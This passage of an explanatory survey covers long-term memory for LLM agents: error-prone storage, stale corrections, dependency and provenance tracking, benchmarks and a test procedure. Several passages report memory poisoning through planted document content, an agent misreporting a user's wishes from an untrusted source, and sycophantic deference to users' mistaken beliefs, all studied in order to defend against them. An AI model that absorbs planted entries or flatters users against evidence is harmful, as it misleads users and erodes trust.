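Some newer systems choose more carefully what to store. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that can store information from a new message, search earlier conversation, hold the message until more is known, or ignore it. If a user writes "she can't eat them", a system that has to write an entry at once may attach the problem to the wrong person. MemReader can first search for who "she" is. Its training gives the largest penalty for wrongly deciding to store something, because that puts a false entry in the memory.

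In its developers' tests, MemReader did better than existing extraction systems on HaluMem's shorter dataset and two other benchmarks. Several of its authors also created HaluMem, and the company MemTensor did much of the work on both, so another group should repeat the test. Yang and colleagues' TrustMem, the model trained to consolidate memories, stored 56.7% of the facts in the same dataset, compared with 42.9% for Mem0, but it made only 46.8% of updates correctly, no better than Zep.

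In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) have a model check each new entry against the most similar existing ones. If two entries conflict, the system keeps the one with better evidence or flags both for a person to review. When the researchers put 50 errors into guidelines on high blood pressure, the check found 33 and the best competing system found 7.

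This check catches an error only if the store already holds something that contradicts it. If "User is allergic to peanuts" is the first entry about allergies, nothing conflicts with it. The system also scores its confidence in each new fact and asks the user about doubtful ones before storing them. That would help only if the mistaken fact got a low score, which is unlikely if the model misread the message as a plain statement about the user.

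### Old answers that survive a correction

Suppose the assistant had instead stored the fact correctly, as "User's sister is allergic to peanuts but can eat other nuts". Over the next few months it adds notes such as "Suggested almond bars, since peanuts are the sister's only allergy". Then the user says her sister now reacts to all nuts. The assistant stores this, but a search for dessert ideas may return four old notes and one new one. The old notes all come from a single remark, though they look like four pieces of evidence.

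Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured this effect. For each of 190 questions from existing datasets, they stored a wrong answer borrowed from another question and then gave the memory one of three histories:

- Once: the system stores the wrong answer and does nothing more with it.
- Read: it also retrieves the wrong answer six times.
- Write: after each of the six retrievals, it also stores a new entry that repeats the answer.

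They then added the same correction to every history, ran 30 searches without storing anything, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer the question. They repeated this with four memory systems, including A-MEM and Mem0.

Reading alone did not reduce accuracy. With the "once" and "read" histories, 98.4% of the final answers were correct and none repeated the old answer. With the "write" history, accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, depending on the memory system, and the model gave the old answer 20% to 23% of the time.

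To measure how much of a search result the old claim takes up, Li and colleagues use a score they call echo density:

echo density = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ, where wᵣ = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

Here r is an entry's rank in the results, bᵣ is 1 if the entry descends from the old claim and 0 if not, and sᵣ is the entry's similarity to the original claim. The weight wᵣ makes higher-ranked entries count for more.

If a search returns four entries, with the old claim first and three unrelated ones below it, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The density is then 1/2.56 = 0.39, about what the researchers measured before any copying. If a search returns five entries, with the correction first and exact copies of the old claim in the other four places, the density is 1.95/2.95 = 0.66. The measured values stayed close to 0.66 through all 30 searches, so the old claim did not fade after the copying stopped.

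#### A fix that uses the source of each entry

Li and colleagues' remedy leaves the store unchanged and controls what reaches the prompt:

1. It groups entries that descend from the same source and lets only one from each group through.
2. It holds back entries that a verified correction has replaced.
3. It instructs the model to prefer verified facts, and checks the draft answer against them.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% and the share of old answers fell from 10.6% to 2.8%. With Kimi K2.6, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 91.6% and the share of old answers fell from 10.8% to 3.8%. The 82.5% matches the average of the "read" and "write" results, so it understates the damage from copying, which alone lowered accuracy to about 67%.

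Much of the gain comes from supplying the right answer. Using only the first two steps cut old answers to 1.2% of the total, but accuracy dropped to 63.7% because the model often had no usable replacement. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the model also received the verified fact, which in this test was the correct answer to the question. In ordinary use, someone has to provide that correction.

The fix lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2% when the correction was missing or unreliable. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning from 78.5% to 69.0%, because the model had not been repeating old answers there and the fix only removed useful context. In shopping, where the model often repeated old answers, the fix raised accuracy from 61% to 87%.

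The experiment doesn't show how often real assistants copy claims this way, since the researchers planted each claim and arranged the copying. Some of the planted answers were also absurd, such as "abstract art" for the place someone had moved from. A plausible old answer could be harder for a model to reject. A sensible precaution is not to store an agent's own answer as a new fact when the conversation has added no information.

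### Conclusions that outlast their reasons

Grouping copies doesn't help with an entry that relies on the old fact without repeating it. Suppose the assistant stored "The marzipan recipe is suitable for user's sister" because marzipan contains almonds and she was allergic only to peanuts. If the user later says she reacts to all nuts, a search for the marzipan recipe may return only the old conclusion, because the new entry doesn't mention marzipan.

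In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in agents that publish software. In one of their examples, an agent checks a code library and records that it passed. The library relies on an AI model, which relies on a digital signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key's owner has revoked it. Six sessions after that, the user asks for the library, and the agent publishes it without checking it again.

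Every entry in that store was true when the agent wrote it, and the revoked key doesn't contradict the stored result for the library, so a system that looks for contradictions has little to find. Even for the items that the failure notices named, Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, marked only 90 of 184 earlier passing results as out of date.

#### Recording what a result depends on

The Tether system adds a field called `derived_from` to each stored result, listing the exact versions of everything the result depends on. The model fills in this field when it stores the result, because the relevant facts are usually in its context then. An item passes only if its own check holds and everything it depends on also passes.

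Before giving stored results to the agent, the software follows these links through the whole store without using a language model. If it finds a failure, or a newer version of something a result depends on, it marks that result as unsettled and the agent has to check it again.

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on 720 simulated requests to publish software, research or manufactured parts. In 1,364 cases, an item should have failed because of something it depended on. The agent published the item in 844 of these cases (62%) with an ordinary memory of facts, and in four (0.3%) with Tether. With the ordinary memory, the share published rose with the distance to the failure, from 55% at one dependency step to 71% at three or more.

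An agent that checked everything made 4.05 checks per request, and Tether's made 2.54, which is 37% fewer. The agent with ordinary memory made 1.08, so Tether's safety still requires more than twice as many checks as trusting the store. The researchers also tried distrusting every stored result after any failure. This was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, and the gap would probably grow in a busy system where something is always failing.

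With the ordinary memory, the agent still published 25% of the affected items even when the model that wrote entries and the model that read them could both see the entire store.

Tether works well only if the model records the links. In the main test, users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for the check. When they stated it in an earlier session, the agent published 9.4% of the affected items, and when they stated it in a later one, 22.1%. Almost all of these errors came from missing links. The agent wrongly published 40 of 81 items when a link was missing, compared with 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed more of the links and failures, and published 30% even in the main test. Wang and colleagues advise checking everything if links may be incomplete and even one failure would be unacceptable. People talking about food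 will rarely list dependencies as fully as a software build log does, so a personal assistant's links will probably have gaps.

#### Looking for dependencies later

A system can also search for broken dependencies when it is about to use an entry. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that rejoins a team after the others have changed the plans. Its stored itinerary may name a hotel they have since replaced. When the agent returns, a model searches the changes for any that might invalidate a stored item, and a second step verifies each suspected case.

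On a benchmark of indirect changes, a Qwen model reached 52.3% accuracy with this approach, compared with 30.0% for the best of the main comparison methods. The approach gave no consistent gain when each update stated what it replaced. It would therefore be useful mainly for changes like the sister's new allergy, where the update doesn't mention the marzipan.

The search used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lower-token methods. Another system, which works out the consequences of each change as it arrives, scored 80.6% on part of the benchmark, compared with TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens.

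### Entries whose source nobody can trace

The pointers in Generative Agents show which entries a conclusion cites, but anyone checking the conclusion also needs to know what kind of evidence those entries are. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) describe an agent that reads an untrusted document containing a claim that the user likes her data to be public. A background process summarises the claim as one of her preferences. Weeks later the agent tells her that she asked for the information to be shared.

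Their remedy is typed provenance, in which every entry carries a label for how the agent came by it. In simplified form:

- Seen: the agent recorded the event directly.
- Told: an identified person reported it.
- Inferred: the agent derived it from other entries.
- Unverified: it came from an unchecked document, a guess or the model's general knowledge.

A rewritten entry can't have a stronger label than its evidence supports. If any of that evidence is unverified, the entry can't be labeled "seen" or "told". A message from the user supports an entry saying that she reported something, but not one saying that the agent saw it happen. He and Yu also count two entries as independent evidence only if they have no original source in common. Under this rule, all the assistant's notes that peanuts are the sister's only allergy count as one piece of evidence.

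The labels matter most when the agent replies. Before a reply goes out, a release check splits it into claims and looks up each one about the user or the agent. A claim passes only if an accepted entry supports it, the entry is still valid, and the recipient is allowed to know it. The check blocks claims that fail, sends them back for revision or adds a qualification, such as that the records conflict. If the store has nothing on a subject, the agent can say that it has no record, but not that the claim is false.

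He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases. Nineteen involved unsafe claims, such as an expired permission or a preference the user had since changed. The full check let none of the 19 through without a qualification and passed all five legitimate claims. A simpler rule that used only source labels let through 18 of the 19.

This tests the rules without a language model. He and Yu wrote the cases themselves and supplied the claims in structured form. A real system would have to extract claims from ordinary sentences and match them to entries, and mistakes there could let a false claim through or block a true one.

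#### A known source can still be wrong

TRACE also requires a record of where each entry came from. Xiong and colleagues note that this step works "without certifying that the source statement is true". For example, the user may have misheard her sister, who is actually allergic to sesame. The entry would then be false despite a perfect record of its source, though the record would identify someone to ask.

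A log of the entries an agent used also does not show which of them support its decision. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate what influenced a decision from what supports it, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey tests the whole chain from source to action.

People can also plant false entries, for example in a document that they expect an agent to read. In *MEMSECBENCH*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. When the agents later cleaned up their memories, they removed the planted content without losing legitimate entries in only 56.1% of those cases. Labelling text from documents separately from the user's own instructions should make planted entries easier to find.

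### What the peanut entry would need

With fields for its source and dependencies, the allergy entry and the conclusion about marzipan might look like this:

| Field | Allergy | Marzipan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | User's sister is allergic to peanuts but can eat other nuts | The marzipan recipe is suitable for user's sister |
| Source | User's message of 3 March | Assistant's reply of 10 March |
| Kind | Told | Inferred |
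| Date | 3 March | 10 March |
| Depends on | No other entry | The allergy entry and the recipe |
| Expiry | Ask again after six months | When the allergy entry or the recipe changes |

The software can fill in the date and the link to the message automatically, so those fields should be dependable. The model has to work out the claim, the kind and the dependencies, and it can get them wrong. If the original peanut entry were labelled "told", it would look well supported, but a checker could still follow the link to the message and see that the user was talking about her sister.

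When the user reports the new allergy, the assistant should mark the old allergy entry as replaced and keep it for reference. The dependency field lets the software withdraw the marzipan conclusion, even though nobody has mentioned marzipan. If the user forgets to report the change, only the expiry date prompts the assistant to ask about it. Six months is a guess, and a designer would choose other limits for other facts. For example, a note that the sister is staying for the weekend can expire on Monday, and her name needs no expiry date.

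### What the extra care costs

Writing to memory is already the slow part of many systems. In the HaluMem tests, Mem0 took 2,768 minutes to store the shorter dataset and 42 minutes to search it. Storing took about 5.5 seconds per turn of conversation, even without added fields for dependencies or expiry.

A strict system will also reject some entries that are still good. Tether withdrew 9.6% of the passing results for items that were still sound, because something they depended on had a newer version. A fresh check doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the result. When Xiong and colleagues added TRACE to four memory systems on a benchmark with explicit updates, the measure of valid information available to the agent fell by up to 3 percentage points. If a personal assistant rejects a good entry, it has to ask the user about something she has already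 explained, and she may stop answering if this happens often.

The full set of fields is therefore best reserved for facts that could do serious harm if wrong, such as allergies, permissions and payment details. A date and a link to the original message are probably enough for something like a favourite coffee.

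## Testing a memory system before relying on it

Developers choosing a memory system usually start with its score on a public benchmark, most often LoCoMo or LongMemEval. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 systems and found that these two accounted for 62% of benchmark use. The developers of half the systems used a single benchmark and reported nothing about cost or speed. Both benchmarks score an agent's answers but don't check whether its stored entries are true.

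### What four common benchmarks ask

#### LoCoMo

The LoCoMo benchmark has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. According to *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, language models playing invented characters wrote the conversations, and people then checked and edited them. The conversations average about 16,000 tokens, which any current model can read at once. The original score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, but many teams now have a model judge each answer.

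One of the five question types gives an agent full marks for replying that no information is available, so a system that stores nothing can score well on them. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) therefore leaves these questions out of its main score. Other questions test reasoning as much as memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of a question about what Jon and Gina have in common. The answer is that both lost their jobs and started businesses, but an agent could retrieve the facts about each person and still miss the connection.

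#### LongMemEval

LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They test whether the assistant can find facts, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, keep up with changed facts, and decline to answer when the history lacks the answer. The usual version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and a longer one has 1.5 million. penfieldlabs (2026) objects in *We audited LoCoMo* that the shorter histories fit in modern context windows, so the benchmark tests the window more than the memory. The benchmark can still show how much a memory system loses compared with giving the model the full history.

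#### MemoryAgentBench

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, feed an agent between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens, one piece at a time, before asking questions. Their benchmark covers four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval is finding a particular fact or event.
- Test-time learning is picking up a skill from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
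- Long-range understanding is using a whole text, for instance to summarise a novel.
- Selective forgetting is using the newer of two conflicting facts.

To test the last ability, the researchers follow each true fact with an altered version and tell the agent to trust the one with the higher serial number. Some questions require a chain of facts, such as where someone's spouse died. No method got more than 28% of these right with 262,000 tokens of history. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% with 6,000 tokens but 14% with 32,000, so the questions are answerable and the length of the history makes them difficult.

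A system could do well on this test by always accepting the latest statement. Because the later statement is the false one, the system earns credit for replacing a true entry with a false one, and the test can't show whether it would resist a mistaken correction.

#### MemoryArena

In these three benchmarks, the agent answers questions about a history it had no part in. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents carry out 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each step runs as a separate session, so the agent needs some form of memory to carry information forward. In a shopping task, it might buy a television and later have to choose a stand that fits. In a travel task, people join a trip one at a time, and a newcomer may ask to have dinner with someone whose plans the agent has already made. The other tasks are web searches that add one condition at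 a time, and derivations from mathematics and physics papers.

Each task gets a success score for the final result and a progress score for the steps along the way:

progress = steps passed / steps in the task

An agent that correctly buys four of six matching products gets 0.67 for progress and 0 for success.

With GPT-5-mini as the agent, average success was 16% with the full history in the prompt, 12–14% with memory systems such as Letta and Mem0, and 17–20% with search over records of past sessions. On web searches, which produce very long histories, success was 6% with the full history and 28% with keyword search. No method completed any of the travel plans.

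He and colleagues conclude that agents with near-perfect scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo do badly when they have to act on what they remember. But the travel result is weak evidence of a memory problem. Each step requires filling 30 slots in an itinerary, and agents failed even when given the full history, so planning may have been the obstacle. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

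### What a high score leaves open

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. The table shows results for the simplest design, which puts as much of the history as possible in the prompt. *User as Code* (2026) presents a system that stores facts about a user as program data, and *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares six memory set-ups.

| Source | Answering model | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
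|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Three open-weight models | 59–69% | 11–19% |
| *User as Code* | Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 85% |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 51% |

The paper on a system called MAGMA reports that this baseline scores only 48% on LoCoMo, according to a test question that Sheverev and colleagues drew from the paper. A new system that scored 75% would look excellent compared with 48% but poor compared with 94%.

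The studies used different answering models and judges, and different amounts of text reached the prompt. Huang and colleagues used a version of LongMemEval with histories of about 355,000 tokens, probably too long for their models' context windows. Goel and colleagues set a fixed token budget and kept only the latest messages that fit.

The model that writes the entries also affects accuracy. *Eywa* (2026) reports tests of a memory system of the same name on LoCoMo. Qwen3 32B scored 80% over four types of question when it answered from a store that Claude Sonnet had written, but at most 78% on any one type when it had written the store itself. A developer who plans to write entries with a cheap model should therefore test the system with that model.

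Errors in a benchmark matter more when scores are near the maximum. penfieldlabs found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) and found that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong replies. A system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% if the judge followed the answer key strictly. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reports 94.4%, though it may have used a different set of questions. At this level, a difference of a point or two may reflect the judge more than the memory system.

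Benchmark questions, like those in the deep memory retrieval test, usually make clear what the agent has to remember. Li, Guo and colleagues point out in *Locomo-Plus* that a good reply often depends on a user's goals or circumstances that the later request doesn't mention.

### Broader comparisons

Goel and colleagues' framework, released in November 2026, has ten benchmarks covering performance, efficiency, privacy, security and user sovereignty, their term for a user's control over what the system keeps. They report each dimension separately rather than as one combined score. Their tests include BEAM, which contains questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens, and their own prototype, MilaMem. HippoRAG 2 stores passages and finds them through a graph of the facts they contain.

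| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM (1M tokens) | Tasks with a privacy leak | Deletions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in prompt | 93.8% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 68.9% | 0% |
| Letta | 74.2% | 54.6% | 45.9% | 62.3% | 19% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
| MilaMem | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 57.6% | 47% |

No system did best on every performance test. HippoRAG 2 led on BEAM, but it also had the most privacy leaks. In the privacy test, an agent writes a message for a particular recipient and should include only the details that suit the purpose. HippoRAG 2's messages were helpful in 95% of tasks but revealed something private in 72%. When a second model screened what MilaMem retrieved, MilaMem's leaks fell from 58% of tasks to 32%, and its helpful messages fell from 75% to 70%.

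At most six of 164 edits took effect in any system. The test is demanding because the agent must also update answers that depend on the changed fact, as with the marzipan recipe. Some of the zeros for deletion result from how the researchers connected the systems. For example, Mem0 can delete an entry by its identifier, but the test set-up didn't offer that function.

The security test covered only MilaMem. Misleading entries that the researchers planted in its memory influenced 60% of its answers. This fell to 11% when a model screened entries both before storage and after retrieval.

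Each figure comes from a single run of one configuration, and nobody compared the judging models' decisions with human ones. Goel and colleagues also list seven desirable behaviours that their suite doesn't test:

- consolidating entries in a way that helps with later tasks
- keeping planted content from gaining credibility when the system consolidates it
- finding and removing or flagging planted content during consolidation
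- following the user's rules on when to use an entry
- asking permission before storing something, where the user requires it
- asking permission before using something, where the user requires it
- preventing attackers from getting around those rules

The suite also doesn't test memory shared by several people, or tasks such as browsing websites. The lack of a consolidation test is a serious gap because repeated rewriting can turn a useful memory into a harmful one. None of the ten benchmarks measures what fraction of stored entries is true.

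In their June 2026 comparison of twelve systems, Zhou and colleagues also changed one component of a system at a time. They found that each round of compressing, summarising or extracting facts lost some information. Updating only the affected part of a store was more cost-efficient than reorganising all of it. Highly structured systems took longer, but their accuracy did not consistently rise to match.

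The best design also depends on whether the agent has to answer questions or act. In Huang and colleagues' tests of 11 methods, retrieving more entries helped with questions about conversations but hurt decisions in household and similar tasks. In one model they examined, a larger block of retrieved text drew attention away from the current situation. A LoCoMo score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will process refunds.

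### True memories that agents misuse

*MemSyco-Bench* examines sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against the evidence. It tests whether an agent can ignore a remembered belief when the question is factual, apply a preference only in the situation it was meant for, and follow evidence that conflicts with a memory. Two further tasks test whether the agent uses the current preference after a change and personalises a reply when it should.

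In a first experiment, a user's mistaken belief was added to the prompt before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%, and the rate at which it went along with the user rose from 24% to 52%. With complete memory systems, the model's accuracy on factual questions was between 56% and 63%, compared with 74% without memory. An entry such as "User was taught that the Great Wall is visible from space" may accurately record what the user said, but the agent is wrong to treat it as evidence about the wall.

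Simple instructions did not solve the problem. With the full conversation in the prompt, advising the model to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points on conflicts between memory and evidence. But the same advice lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in all four set-ups tested.

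Ordinary benchmarks would miss much of this. On LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two others, the agent had the right evidence but still answered wrongly in only 6–14% of all cases. It failed to retrieve the evidence far more often.

#### Searching for failures automatically

A fixed list of questions covers only a few of the ways a user might ask for something. Software testers deal with this by fuzzing, in which a program generates many variations of an input and looks for ones that cause a failure. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, apply it to agent memory with a tool called U-Fuzz. It makes one change at a time, either to the question or to the store, and each change has an expected effect:

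| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | The answer stays the same |
| Ask about another stored fact | The answer matches that fact |
| Ask about something never stored | The agent gives no factual answer |
| Update an entry | The new value ranks above the old one |
| Delete an entry | The agent no longer retrieves or uses it |
| Change an unrelated entry | The answer and its evidence stay the same |

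An agent should give the same answer to "Where does Emma live?" and "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" The testing tool keeps variations that retrieve new memory entries or new combinations of entries, and builds further variations from them.

In 8,000 runs on LoCoMo conversations, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 distinct failures in Mem0, 54 in MemOS, 62 in Graphiti and 73 in A-MEM. Testing with random changes found between 13 and 22. These counts don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, because the tool merges repeated failures and searches for new ones. Some failures involve only the order of the retrieved entries, so the user might still get a correct answer. The method also found failures when the testers could see only the final replies, which makes it useful for testing commercial assistants that don't show what they retrieve.

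### A test procedure

A developer can combine these methods into five tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The tests should use the model that will write the memory entries in practice and, where possible, the agent's real tasks.

#### 1. Compare with no memory, full history and raw records

Running the agent without memory shows how much it can do without it. On Evo-Memory, a set of tasks in which an agent could learn from earlier ones, the best set-up in Goel and colleagues' tests scored 81.8%, but the same agent scored 80.4% with no memory.

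Comparing the memory system with a model given the full history, where it fits in the context window, shows what the system loses. Comparing it with a search over the raw records shows whether rewriting them into entries was worthwhile. In several consolidation experiments, it was not. All versions should use the same model, similar limits on retrieved text and the same instructions about guessing. MemGPT's deep memory retrieval test did not meet all of these conditions. If a model judges the answers, the developer should first give it some deliberately wrong ones to see how many it accepts.

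If two systems each score around 70% on separate sets of 100 questions, a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Giving both systems the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

#### 2. Check a sample of entries against their sources

To check what a memory system has stored, the developer draws entries at random and has someone compare each with the message or log it came from. Asking the agent questions isn't enough, because it can leave many entries unretrieved. After 8,000 runs on the LoCoMo benchmark, U-Fuzz had retrieved only 46–67% of the entries in each system, so errors in the rest would have gone unnoticed.

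Suppose an audit of 200 entries finds 16 false ones. That is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. If an answer draws on five entries and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is false is:

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34, or 34%

Using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 23% to 50%. The share of wrong answers may differ, since a false entry may not affect the reply. Errors are rarely independent. If most of the 16 errors come from one misunderstood remark about the sister's allergy, nearly all answers about food may rely on false entries, while answers about travel are unaffected.

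False entries may also be retrieved at a different rate from true ones. If the false 8% were retrieved twice as often, they would make up about 15% of the entries the model reads. A second sample, drawn from entries that reached the prompt, would measure this share directly.

A random sample can easily miss rare, dangerous errors. If none of the 200 sampled entries contains a life-threatening error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 entries in a store of 10,000. Someone should therefore check every entry about allergies, payments or permissions. The developer should also check whether important facts in a sample of messages reached the store, as the HaluMem benchmark does.

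#### 3. Remove, corrupt or replace entries

This test shows whether the agent actually uses an entry. Working on a copy of the store, the developer changes one entry and repeats a request that depends on it, such as what to bake for the user's sister:

- Remove the entry about her peanut allergy. If the agent still avoids peanuts, it either has the fact from another entry or avoids them for some other reason.
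- Corrupt it, so that the allergy belongs to the brother. If the agent now suggests peanut biscuits for the sister, it trusts the entry without checking the original message.
- Replace it with an irrelevant entry of the same length. This shows whether a change in the answer came from losing the fact or just from having a shorter prompt.

The developer should run each version several times to allow for chance variation. They should also add a true but irrelevant entry, such as a record that the user holds a mistaken belief about a factual question, to see whether the agent defers to that belief.

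#### 4. Issue a correction and check later answers

The developer should first check that the agent can recall the old fact. Goel and colleagues count an edit or deletion as successful only if the agent answered correctly beforehand, so a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never learned. The user then states the correction in ordinary words, and the developer starts a new session so that the agent can't reread the correction.

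The follow-up questions should include a direct question, a rephrased version of it, and a question about something that depended on the old fact, such as whether the marzipan recipe is still safe. After a deletion, it also helps to check the stored data directly, because MilaMem hides a deleted entry from search but keeps the text in its log, which the user may not expect.

The developer should also send a false correction, for example by uploading a document that states the sister has outgrown her allergy. A system that accepts every correction would handle the true one properly but would also accept the false one.

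#### 5. Run long enough for decline to show

A memory can improve for a while before it gets worse, as GPT-5.5's did on the grid puzzles. The developer should therefore repeat the same test questions at intervals, each time on a copy of the store so that the questions don't become part of the memory. Repeating the entry audit at the start and end would show whether the share of false entries has risen.

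The test should cover many rounds of memory processing, such as summarising or merging. A system that consolidates its memory every night completes only seven rounds in a one-week trial. Developers can replay a year of old conversations in days, but the agent's replies in those conversations are already fixed. They also need some long runs in which the agent acts on its memory and stores the results, to see whether its own mistakes build up in the store.
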